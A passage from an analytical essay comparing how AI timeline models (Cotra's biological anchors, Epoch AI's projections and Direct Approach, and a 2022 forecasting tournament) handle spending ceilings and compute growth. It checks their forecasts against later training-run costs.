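| 0.1% of GDP | 2035 | $32 billion | 2×10³¹ | 2055 |
| 1% of GDP | 2042 | $400 billion | 2×10³² | 2047 |
| 5% of GDP | 2047 | $2.3 trillion | 1×10³³ | 2044 |

Lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% of GDP delays the 10³² FLOP run by more than seven years, while raising it to 5% brings the run forward by less than three. At 5%, the project can afford the run before spending reaches the ceiling, so raising the ceiling further would make no difference. Someone who thinks 1% is too low therefore has less reason to dispute Cotra's results than someone who thinks it is too high.

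Cotra entered the ceiling as a single number. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects to her use of single values for parameters in general, because the final probabilities then leave out uncertainty about those parameters. Varying the ceiling alone from 0.1% to 5% of GDP shifts the date of a 10³² FLOP training run by about a decade.

### The Manhattan and Apollo projects

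Cotra based the 1% on two American projects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Heim cites a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey that had already assumed a megaproject at 1% of US GDP. Carey extrapolated the much faster spending growth of that time and projected that it would reach the limit within 3.5 to 10 years, or between about 2021 and 2028.

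Cotra's percentages for the Manhattan and Apollo projects are totals over several years, which average 0.34% and 0.9% of GDP a year. Daniel Dewey, in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), scaled the projects' annual budgets to the US economy of 2020 and got $60 billion and $140 billion, or about 0.3% and 0.7% of GDP. Heim summarises the precedents as around 0.5% of GDP for four years and explains the higher figure of 1% by the greater economic and strategic value of AI.

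There is also the question of what to compare with a training run. The Manhattan Project's budget paid for everything the project did, and Cotra's 1% is for the compute of one run. Her own estimate that a project costs 2 to 10 times its final run allows a correction:

| Project | Total, as a share of one year's GDP | Final run, if paid from the total | Average per year | Final run, if paid from one year's budget |
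|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 1.7% | 0.17–0.85% | 0.34% | 0.03–0.17% |
| Apollo | 3.6% | 0.36–1.8% | 0.9% | 0.09–0.45% |

If a government saved up for one training run at the end of a programme, 1% of GDP would be within the range for Apollo and slightly above the range for Manhattan. If it trained a new flagship model every year, both precedents would suggest less than 0.5%. The first scenario fits Cotra's question fairly well, since she wanted to know when someone could afford to train a transformative model once. The second is closer to how AI companies work. Dewey had it in mind when he used the same two precedents to estimate spending of $10–100 billion on each of a few large runs a year, or roughly 0.05–0.5% of US GDP per run.

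At the rental prices Cotra used, a 90-day run costs about 16% of the price of its cluster, so a $400 billion run would need roughly $2.5 trillion of hardware. This is about 6% of US GDP in 2042 under Cotra's growth assumptions. A longer run would need a smaller cluster, and other customers could use the machines for the rest of the year, but the industry around the run would still have to be far larger than either precedent.

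Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* avoids part of this problem by matching the peak GDP share of the two projects with total investment in compute. It also assumes that the US government pools private companies' compute. Under these assumptions, Epoch AI finds that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by the end of 2027, whereas Cotra's path reaches that size in 2035.

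Hadshar, writing in a personal capacity in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, objects that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are an upper bound. Hadshar argues that governments may never organise a national effort on that scale, and that a company could do it alone only if wealth were very concentrated. Dewey puts Google's 2020 revenue at about $180 billion, or 0.86% of US GDP, so a training run at Cotra's ceiling would have cost more than Google's entire revenue that year. Hadshar agrees that spending above 1% seems unlikely, and would set the median lower.

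*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses lower ceilings of $1 billion and $100 billion, the higher of which is 0.1% of world GDP. According to the paper, spending could go well beyond $100 billion if a project spread it over many years, but will probably stay below that unless human-level AI has arrived or is close. That condition weakens the case against Cotra's ceiling, because she was asking what a company would pay if it had good reason to think a transformative model was within reach.

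### Whose economy, and whose money

When Cotra circulated the draft, one reader questioned tying the ceiling to the largest national economy, because the likely spenders are multinational companies whose fortunes depend on the world economy. The reader thought the ceiling could therefore be about four times higher. If spending doubles every two years, it would reach this higher ceiling a little over four years later. The 10³² FLOP run would come less than three years earlier, for the same reason as with the 5% ceiling.

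Cotra replied that she had considered using a share of world output, but had wanted to lower the percentage when she tried it, because she expected coordination across the world to remain weaker than coordination within something the size of a nation. The dollar figure would have been much the same, and she chose national GDP because it offered more reference points. This is a sensible defence of the dollar amount, but it makes national GDP only a convenient unit of measurement, which is no reason for a company's budget to follow American growth of 3% a year.

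The reader also doubted that past government megaprojects are much of a guide to what future companies will spend. A company has no army or pension system to pay for, so it can put a larger share of its resources into AI, but it has far fewer resources than a government. The reader guessed that these two differences would roughly cancel and leave the total near 1% of GDP, a guess based on intuition as much as Cotra's figure is.

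Cotra herself suggested a more direct method, which is to estimate how much wealth a transformative model would create, how much of it the developer would keep and how large the leading company would be, and then work out what a rational company would spend. A company that gave a $400 billion training run a one-in-ten chance of success would need a payoff of at least $4 trillion if it succeeded. That isn't an absurd sum for a technology as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, so a profit-based limit could be well above 1% of GDP. The limit could also be far below 1% for a company that expects its competitors to catch up within months. Later modellers have built this kind of limit into their projections.

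The reader thought companies or their owners might spend more than the expected profit justified, for instance out of curiosity or philanthropy. Cotra thought they were more likely to spend less than it justified. If a transformative model would be unprecedentedly profitable, a company might want to spend more than it could raise. Access to capital would then set the ceiling, as it did in her estimate for 2040.

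### The 2022 revision and the billion-dollar run

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. But technology shares had fallen sharply, and she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than before.

The large change was in the price of compute. Hadshar reports that Cotra raised her figure for 2025 from 4×10¹⁷ to 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cotra gave three reasons. She had used Nvidia's V100 as the reference chip, and its successor, the A100, was 2–3 times as powerful per dollar. Large companies also paid 2–3 times less than the rental price of about $1 an hour that she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from about a third to perhaps a half. Together, these corrections would raise the figure by a factor of between 6 and 13.5. Her revision raised it by a factor of 9.5,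 which increases the compute available in every year by that factor. Raising the spending ceiling by the same factor would have its full effect only once spending reached the new ceiling.

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was too high, at least for runs whose cost outsiders can estimate. She had expected a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 about $40 million in 2022. The best comparison for the beginning of 2025 is GPT-4.5, which cost around $400 million, or about $330 million in the 2020 dollars Cotra used. That is a third of her central forecast and close to her conservative forecast of $300 million. An undisclosed run may have cost more, and Cotra had expected the most expensive runs to remain unpublished.

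A factor of three is a modest error for a forecast that costs would rise a thousandfold in five years. Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost $490 million, which is roughly 1.3×10¹⁸ FLOP per 2020 dollar. That is three times what Cotra forecast in 2020 and a third of what she forecast in 2022. Her original forecasts imply 5.5×10²⁶ FLOP for the middle of 2025, when xAI released the model. This was almost exactly right because her overestimate of spending and her underestimate of FLOP per dollar cancelled out. With the 2022 price and spending still at $1 billion, the compute forecast would have been about ten times too high.

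Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, calls Cotra "pretty close" on both spending and price. It attributes the late date of her original forecast mainly to algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which actually improved by 200%. The verdict on spending is fair for the level in 2025 but too generous about the growth rate. Cotra projected that the cost of a training run would grow by a factor of 1.41 a year from 2025, while Epoch AI currently estimates a factor of 3.5. If growth continued at Epoch's rate, the cost of a run would reach 1% of US GDP around the end of 2030, more than a decade earlier than Cotra projected.

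Most of that difference comes from the slowdown that Cotra assumed would begin in 2025. If spending had kept doubling every six months from $1 billion, it would have reached the 1% ceiling in 2029. Switching to a two-year doubling time delayed this by 13 years, almost twice the delay that a tenfold higher ceiling would have caused.

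## Projections that slow the growth rate instead of capping spending

In Cotra's model, the date when fast growth ends matters more than the level of the ceiling. Some forecasters estimate how long compute can keep doubling at its recent pace, then assume its growth returns to a slower historical rate around a "reversion date". These projections need no separate term for spending, but the reversion date comes from estimates of what developers can afford. Those estimates began with a trend that OpenAI published in 2018.

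### How long budgets could support the 2018 trend

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth each year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years. They based the estimate on only about 15 models and aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of 2 or 3.

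Amodei and Hernandez thought the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars to buy. The world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". On OpenAI's own trend, spending would have reached that limit in about five years, because going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 5.3 orders of magnitude and compute was growing by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year. Falling chip prices would have added a year or so.

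Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, did this kind of calculation two months later. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million, including the experiments before the final run, and assumed that the price of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. A government might spend up to $200 billion on one experiment, or 1% of US GDP, the same share that the US had spent on the Manhattan Project. (Like Cotra's percentages, that 1% is a total over several years.) A company might spend up to $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google.

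Carey estimated that companies could keep up with the trend for 3.7 to 4.6 years and a government for 4.9 to 6. Chips specialised for AI might cut prices by another factor of 1,000, which would add 3 to 4 years. These estimates gave Carey an overall range of 3.5 to 10 years. Carey found that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of orders of magnitude per year, which should be 1.03. Correcting this shortens every estimate by less than a year.

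Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, priced the same trend at Google's cloud rates, which gave about 1.9×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar if chips always ran at full speed. They expected a $450 million run using 9×10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021. If the trend continued, the cost of a run would match that of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), by October 2022 and that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023. It would pass US GDP in June 2026, or only eleven months later if compute per dollar doubled every two years.

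Lohn and Musser also checked the supply of chips. They estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, a deliberately high figure, and that each chip lasted three years. If the trend continued, a single model would need all of those chips for their whole working lives by December 2025. If the true supply were ten times larger, this would happen in December 2026 instead.

| Calculation | Limit on one run | Trend reaches it |
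|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey, government | $200 billion | 2023 to 2024 |
| Lohn and Musser, money | US GDP | June 2026 to May 2027 |
| Lohn and Musser, chips | All data-centre AI chips for three years | December 2025 |

Growth fell below the trend long before any of these dates. AlphaGo Zero used 1.6×10²³ FLOP in 2017 and GPT-3 used 3.1×10²³ in 2020, so compute had only about doubled in two and a half years. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million, less than a thousandth of Carey's limit for companies. Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3 was well below the trend line and suspected that the slowdown had already started. If the trend had continued to mid-2025, a training run would have used about 4.5×10²⁹ FLOP, 900 times as much as Grok 4. Carey had warned that the dates were upper bounds and that growth could stop sooner. Calculating what companies or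 governments can afford gives the latest date at which a trend can end, which may be far from the most likely date.

### Three scenarios for the reversion date

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used data on more than 120 models and found that training compute had doubled about every 6 months since around 2010. Before that, it had doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run trend in the number of transistors on a chip. Large-scale models since 2015 seemed to form a separate group, with compute doubling every 10 months.

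Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI (2022) turned these results into a projection to 2080. They repeated Carey's calculation with the 6-month doubling time and got three scenarios for how long it could last from 2022:

| Scenario | Weight | Price of compute falls tenfold in | Extra time from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 0.75 | 12 years | Very little | 8 years |
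| Middle of the road | 0.20 | 7 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| Bullish | 0.05 | 4 years | 6 years | 18 years |

Each scenario is a probability distribution over reversion dates, centred on roughly 2030, 2034 or 2040. The weights on the scenarios are their best guesses, and the combined distribution averages about 2031. They then simulated 10,000 paths for compute, drawing a new reversion date for each.

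The projection has no explicit ceiling, unlike Cotra's, but the scenarios seem to contain one. Carey's $10 million starting cost and $200 billion limit are 4.3 OOM apart. With a 6-month doubling time compute grows by 0.60 OOM a year, and in the bearish scenario cheaper chips pay for 0.08 of that:

4.3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.08) ≈ 8.3 years

The same calculation gives 9.4 years for the middle scenario and 12.2 for the bullish one. Adding the time from specialised chips raises these to 12.4 and 18.2 years, so all three results match the published durations. The method therefore avoids a new guess about GDP shares mainly because it reuses Carey's 1%. With Carey's $20 billion limit for companies, the reversion dates would come two to three years earlier.

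### The blending formula

Compute growth doesn't switch from one rate to the other overnight. Besiroglu and colleagues blend the two rates with a weight w that falls over time:

g = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w)

w = exp[−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (R − 2022)²)]

Here t is the year and R is the reversion date. They fit g_fast to the models since 2010, drawing a new random sample of the data for each path. For g_slow they take the geometric mean of the rate fitted to earlier models and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, because an estimate from the early data alone has a wide margin of error. Compute then doubles every 6^w × 20^(1−w) months, which is 6 months when w = 1 and 20 months when w = 0.

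Besiroglu and colleagues describe the weight w as a "logistic-like function" that equals one half at the reversion date R. The function is half of a bell curve, and at t = R it equals exp(−1/2), or 0.61. Compute at that date therefore doubles every 9.6 months, rather than the 11 months that a weight of one half would give. The weight takes 18% longer, counting from 2022, to fall to one half, which it reaches in mid-2031 for a reversion date of 2030 and in early 2043 for one of 2040. This error is minor. The slowdown that begins immediately after 2022 matters more, because with a reversion date of 2030, compute in that year is only a fifth of what an unbroken 6-month doubling would give.

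The formula for the path itself has a more serious problem:

compute in year t = compute in 2022 × e^(g × (t − 2022))

This works if g is constant. When g changes, the printed formula applies the latest growth rate to the whole period since 2022. By 2050 almost nothing remains of the fast rate if R is 2030, so compute ends up about where it would have been if it had doubled every 20 months from the start. The correct method adds up each year's growth:

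compute in year t = compute in 2022 × e^(sum of g from 2022 to t)

The next table compares the results of the two methods with the published medians, in powers of ten of FLOP. The calculations use doubling times of exactly 6 and 20 months and start from 10²⁴·¹ FLOP in 2022, which fits the published figure for 2025.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published median | 28.7 | 32.4 | 35.3 |
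| Published 95% interval | 26.7–29.5 | 29.3–34.7 | 31.8–38.9 |
| Formula as printed, R = 2030 | 27.1 | 27.7 | 29.2 |
| Growth summed, R = 2030 | 28.2 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| Growth summed, R = 2034 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 34.4 |
| Growth summed, R = 2040 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 36.4 |

The printed formula gives a result for 2050 that is six orders of magnitude below the published median. Even with a reversion date of 2040, it gives only 10³¹·⁴. The simulation code must therefore have accumulated growth over time, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up.

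Summing the growth doesn't fully reproduce the published numbers either. The published median is above the path for 2034 by 2040, and the gap keeps widening. It should be fairly close to the path for 2030, because three quarters of the weight is on the bearish scenario. Between 2070 and 2080 the published median rises by 2.5 orders of magnitude, a doubling every 14 months. Reversion should be practically complete by then, and the doubling time close to 20 months. The written description doesn't explain the faster rate.

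Besiroglu and colleagues' main result is a projection that compute will pass 10³⁴·³⁶ FLOP, the median of Cotra's biological anchors, around August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. Summing the growth as described gives a date around 2059 if the reversion date is 2030, and around 2050 if it is 2034. Both dates are inside the interval, but the central estimate looks several years too early on the stated assumptions.

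### What the projected compute would cost

Forecasters have good reason to project compute directly, since outsiders can estimate a model's FLOP more reliably than its cost. A compute trend reflects both rising budgets and cheaper chips, so forecasters don't have to separate them.

The disadvantage of projections that slow the growth rate is that they don't show the spending they imply. One can estimate it by starting from Grok 4's 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in mid-2025 and assuming that price-performance grows either 1.49 times a year, which is Epoch AI's current estimate, or at Cotra's slower rate of doubling every 2.5 years.

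| Year | Published median (FLOP) | Cost, 1.49 times a year | Cost, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5×10²⁸ | $6 billion | $11 billion |
| 2040 | 3×10³² | $650 billion | $4 trillion |
| 2050 | 2×10³⁵ | $8 trillion | $170 trillion |

The projected cost of a training run is modest in 2030, but by 2040 it exceeds 1% of US GDP even if chips keep improving at the faster rate. If chips improve at the slower rate and the economy grows by 3% a year, a run in 2050 would cost almost three times US GDP, a result that an explicit spending ceiling would have ruled out.

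The higher-than-expected medians are only part of the reason. In the bearish scenario alone, with growth summed correctly and prices falling tenfold every 12 years as the scenario assumes, compute rises by 8.6 OOM between 2022 and 2050. Cheaper chips account for 2.3 OOM and higher spending for the other 6.2, which takes the cost of a run from $10 million to about $17 trillion, more than a quarter of US GDP. The reversion date came from a spending limit of $200 billion, yet spending passes that limit around 2034 and keeps growing. Compute that doubles every 20 months grows by 0.18 OOM a year, while chips in this scenario improve by only 0.08, so spending must rise by 25% a year indefinitely after the reversion.

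Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that their slow rate might be too fast. They presented their results as projections, not predictions, and thought growth could fall well below the historical 20-month pace if Moore's law broke down and budgets grew only with the economy. This caveat matters more for 2050 than the choice among their three scenarios, because if spending were capped, further growth would have to come from better chips.

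A later forecast, *Slowdown After 2028*, projects that training compute will grow by a factor of 3.55 a year until funding stops increasing, and then by 1.4, the assumed improvement in price-performance. Growth slows around 2028, when a training system would cost $140 billion to buy and could train a model with 5×10²⁸ FLOP. If the faster growth continued to 2030, the system would cost $770 billion, which the author considers probably impossible unless AI has become much more capable by then. The forecast reaches 5×10²⁸ FLOP two years before the median projection of Besiroglu and colleagues does. But growth by a factor of 1.4 a year from 2028 gives only 8×10³¹ FLOP in 2050, about 2,000 times less than theirs.

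### The projection for 2025

Besiroglu and colleagues projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use a median of 8×10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval from 2×10²⁵ to 1.4×10²⁶. Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, six times the median and well above the interval.

The comparison is a little unfair, because compute was projected to double within the year. If the figure is for the beginning of 2025, it was close: xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, that February. By the middle of the year the projected median would have been about 1.5×10²⁶ and the top of the interval about 2.7×10²⁶, only half of Grok 4's compute. The published medians don't reach Grok 4's level until mid-2026, about a year after the model arrived. The interval was also too narrow for this comparison. It covers uncertainty about growth rates and reversion dates, but every path starts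 from the same compute in 2022, and it doesn't allow for one developer training a model far above the trend.

The 6-month doubling time was a better choice than the 10 months that Epoch AI had found for large-scale models. From the same starting point, a 10-month doubling time would have given 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP at the beginning of 2025, a thirtieth of what Grok 4 used. Epoch AI later found that the compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 per year after 2018, or doubled every 5.8 months. Its dashboard for November 2026 gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020, so the average pace shows no sign of reverting.

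Recent growth is weak evidence about when reversion will come. In 2026 the formula gives a doubling time of 6.9 months if the reversion date is 2030 and 6.2 months if it is 2040, a difference too small to detect in a few record-setting models. The two paths differ by only a factor of three in 2030, but by a factor of 5,000 in 2050.

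## Epoch's Direct Approach and forecasters' estimates of spending

Besiroglu and colleagues drew the date of the slowdown at random but set no ceiling on spending. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) includes a ceiling and draws both it and the growth rate from probability distributions. Like Cotra, Epoch AI aimed to estimate when developers could afford to train a transformative model, but it replaced her biological anchors with a compute requirement based on how predictably language models improve as they grow.

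### The spending inputs

| Input | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2023 | $61 million | none (a single value) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 196% | 146–246% |
| Ceiling, as a share of world output | 0.14% | 0.0137–1.46% |
| Yearly growth of world output | 2.6% | 0.4–4.75% |

The central values are the midpoints of the intervals, with the ceiling's midpoint taken on a logarithmic scale. Annual growth of 146% multiplies the cost by 2.46 each year, and growth of 246% multiplies it by 3.46. The starting cost is an early guess at the cost of GPT-4, extended to 2023.

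Epoch AI called the interval for the ceiling tentative and gave no precedent for it. World output was $117 trillion in 2023, so the central value is $165 billion, not far from Cotra's 1% of US GDP. The interval runs from $16 billion, a little below what Carey thought one company could spend on an experiment, to $1.7 trillion, about seven times Cotra's ceiling.

A simple rule joins growth to the ceiling. Let S be what the largest run would cost if growth never slowed, and L the ceiling in the same year. The cost in the model is then:

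cost = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

When S is a tenth of the ceiling, the cost is only 5% below S. The cost is 63% of the ceiling when S equals the ceiling, and 95% when S is three times the ceiling. This curve bends later than a logistic. At half the ceiling, spending still grows at 69% of its original rate, compared with 50% on a logistic. The curve is a Gompertz turned upside down and run backwards in time, so it bends late instead of early. Once spending is close to the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the world economy.

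### From random draws to a spread of paths

For each simulated path, Epoch AI draws a growth rate for spending, a spending ceiling and a rate of economic growth, which stay fixed throughout. It multiplies each year's resulting spending by a simulated FLOP per dollar to get that year's compute. After many simulations, the probability that transformative AI is achievable by a given year is the share of paths on which that year's compute, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds the requirement.

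Keeping one growth rate for the whole path makes the range of projected costs much wider. Without the ceiling, growth at the two ends of the interval gives costs of $33 billion and $362 billion by 2030, which differ by a factor of 11. If Epoch AI drew a new rate every year, fast and slow years would partly cancel out and the range would shrink to a factor of about 2.5.

The next table shows how much the cost of the largest run changes when each input in turn moves from the bottom to the top of its 80% interval and the others stay at their central values.

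| Input moved | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2030 | Cost in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | $0.37–0.73 billion | $31–166 billion | $254 billion throughout |
| Ceiling | $0.53 billion throughout | $19–118 billion | $25 billion to $2.6 trillion |
| Growth of world output | $0.53 billion throughout | $87–94 billion | $176–363 billion |

In 2025, the growth rate affects the projected cost but the ceiling does not. By 2030, varying the growth rate across its interval changes the cost by a factor of five, and varying the ceiling changes it by a factor of six. By 2040, spending has reached the ceiling at every growth rate in the interval, so the growth rate has no effect, and varying the ceiling changes the cost by a factor of about 100.

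Compute also depends on chips, and Epoch AI was very unsure how much developers would gain by specialising chips for AI. Its interval for this gain runs from about 0.04 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, with the total gain capped at 250 times. By 2030 this uncertainty spreads FLOP per dollar by a factor of roughly 15, a wider spread than either spending input produces. By 2040 chips and the spending ceiling contribute similar amounts of uncertainty.

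Epoch AI draws the inputs independently, which probably makes the spread too narrow. If AI turns out to be very profitable, developers will raise their budgets faster and investors will tolerate a higher ceiling, so faster budget growth should tend to go with a higher ceiling. The growth of world output is also drawn independently, even on paths where AI transforms the economy. That hardly affects the date when a transformative model first becomes affordable, but it makes spending after that date hard to interpret.

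### A revision that moved the ceiling forward by ten years

Until October 2023, Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow by 34–91% a year, based on the slow trend among Cottier's large-scale systems. It then changed the interval to 146–246% after deciding that the trend for all significant systems was a better guide. With central values for the other inputs, and if spending growth does not slow, spending reaches the ceiling in 2040 under the old interval and in 2030 under the new one.

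The October 2023 revision also made the ceiling, rather than the growth rate, the spending input that matters most. Under the old growth interval, varying the growth rate across its range changes the projected cost in 2040 by a factor of 29, while varying the ceiling changes it by a factor of only 9. The technical appendix still lists the old growth distribution, so anyone who rebuilds the model from it will get slower spending growth.

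So far the revision looks right. The central path now gives a cost of $530 million in 2025, close to the $490 million that Epoch AI later estimated for Grok 4. The old growth rate gives $160 million. Epoch AI also raised its estimate of algorithmic progress when it changed the spending inputs, and together the changes moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2029. The probability of transformative AI is now 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. It rises slowly after 2050 partly because spending reaches the ceiling long before then on most paths.

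### The 2022 tournament

Epoch AI's intervals are mostly extrapolations. Another way to get a distribution for future spending is to ask people with a good forecasting record, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts until 31 October.

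One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Participants gave a median and outer percentiles for each date, and the tables use the group's middle answer for each percentile. Among the 30 or so superforecasters who answered, the median was $35 million for 2024, about $100 million for 2030 and about $300 million for 2050. The 95th percentiles were $70 million, $250 million and about $1 billion, so the typical superforecaster thought there was only a one in twenty chance that anyone would spend more than $1 billion on a run by the end of 2050.

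The experts' median for 2024 was higher, at $60 million. The experts had started far above the superforecasters and lowered their estimates after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little.

Hadshar summarises the teams' recorded arguments. Forecasters who gave low figures usually multiplied the present cost by a modest factor. Those who gave higher figures started, as Cotra had, from company budgets or national megaprojects and assumed that spending would climb quickly towards them. Several teams noted that training costs had been around $10 million for years, and one pointed out that GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million when the 2018 trend implied hundreds of millions. Teams also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text, and falling chip prices that would make larger budgets unnecessary.

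The point about flat costs was a fair reading of published data. The superforecasters seem to have relied on the same period of flat costs, from AlphaGo Zero to Minerva, that produced Cottier's slow trend for large-scale systems, and expected even less growth than that trend implied.

### How the answers became growth rates

Neither Cotra's model nor Epoch AI's takes a dollar forecast for 2050 as an input. Both need a growth rate, so Hadshar inferred one from the first and last forecasts, which are 26 years apart:

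doubling time = 26 × ln 2 ÷ ln(forecast for 2050 ÷ forecast for 2024)

| Superforecasters | 2024 | 2050 | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $10 million | $50 million | 6.4% | 11.2 years |
| Median | $35 million | $300 million | 8.6% | 8.4 years |
| 95th percentile | $70 million | $1 billion | 11% | 6.7 years |

The amounts for 2050 are rounded and follow from the doubling times.

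This step is fragile because it leaves out the forecast for 2030, which implies that spending would double every 4 years until then and every 12.6 years afterwards. The 8.4-year doubling time matches neither period. If spending kept doubling every 4 years, a training run in 2050 would cost about $3 billion, ten times the median forecast.

The range of growth rates is also much too narrow. Hadshar paired the low forecast for 2024 with the low one for 2050, and the high with the high, which assumes that low spending in 2024 would be followed by low spending in 2050. The forecasters' answers are also consistent with a rise from $10 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2050, which is growth of 19% a year, or with a slow decline from $70 million to $50 million.

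Because the formula uses a ratio, underestimating the 2024 starting point raises the inferred growth rate. If the superforecasters had known that the largest run of 2024 would cost about $400 million and had kept their forecast for 2050, the same formula would have shown spending falling. A growth rate inferred this way is mostly a by-product of two separate guesses about spending levels, though it can look like a considered view about growth.

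### Forty years' difference in Cotra's model

Substituting the superforecasters' median forecasts for spending, chip prices and algorithms moves Cotra's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. The high-growth forecasts give about 2065, and the low-growth forecasts give a date after 2100. The probability that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050 falls to about 20%, less than half of Cotra's figure. Hadshar finds that growth in spending accounts for the largest share of the change, followed by the rate at which compute gets cheaper. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, which offset part of the delay.

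Spending accounts for most of the difference in projected compute for 2050. If the cost of the largest training run starts at $35 million in 2025 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $275 million in 2050, compared with roughly $460 billion on Cotra's path. That is a difference of 3.2 orders of magnitude, with 1.5 from the lower starting cost and the rest from slower growth. Higher chip prices add another 0.9 to the difference in compute. The largest run of 2050 would use about 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 2×10³².

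The 1% ceiling does not affect this result. If spending grows by 8.6% a year and GDP by 3%, it would take more than 160 years for spending to reach the ceiling. Making Cotra's ceiling ten times higher or lower would not change the superforecasters' date.

Hadshar did the same exercise with the Direct Approach model, before Epoch AI raised the model's spending growth rate. The median date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth again made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress, while the starting cost made very little. The superforecasters' 90% interval for spending growth, 6.4–11% a year, was entirely below Epoch AI's 80% interval of 34–91%, and it is much further below the revised interval.

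The superforecasters themselves did not believe any of these dates. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the Direct Approach model with their inputs gave 53%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the survey asked about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. But most of the superforecasters would probably have rejected the models altogether, so the results are better read as a test of how sensitive the models are to spending.

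### How the spending forecasts fared

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024, $35 million, was out of date before the tournament closed. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at an estimated cost of $40–80 million. Hadshar, using an earlier estimate of $50 million, also concludes that the forecast was substantially too low when the superforecasters submitted it.

By the end of 2024 the error was much larger. GPT-4.5 cost around $400 million, which was 11 times the median, almost six times the 95th percentile, and more than the 95th percentile for 2030. Grok 4, at $490 million, passed the median for 2050 about 25 years early. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice what Grok 4 cost, so it was far more accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts, even though she made it two years earlier.

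The usual defence of the forecasts is that they predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed. They also predate Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in early 2023 and any reliable information about GPT-4. The superforecasters were not the only ones surprised by progress in language models in 2022 and 2023. Most experts were too, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023).

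This is a better excuse for the 2024 median than for the narrow intervals. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cotra had published her argument for a billion-dollar training run. A forecaster could reasonably have thought such a run unlikely by 2024. But giving it only about a 5% chance by 2050 required confidence that neither profits nor competition between rich companies would change the scale of spending for 28 years, and some teams had raised both possibilities in their written arguments.

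The tournament's organisers have since scored its first 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on three language benchmarks and a mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Extrapolation would have helped with training costs too. Cottier's simple extension from Minerva, at $60 million for the start of 2025, was still far too low but closer than $35 million.

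The inferred growth rate has been even less accurate than the levels. Epoch AI finds that total compute spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Those budgets cover much more than single training runs, but at the inferred rate of 8.6% a year, spending would take about 17 years to quadruple.

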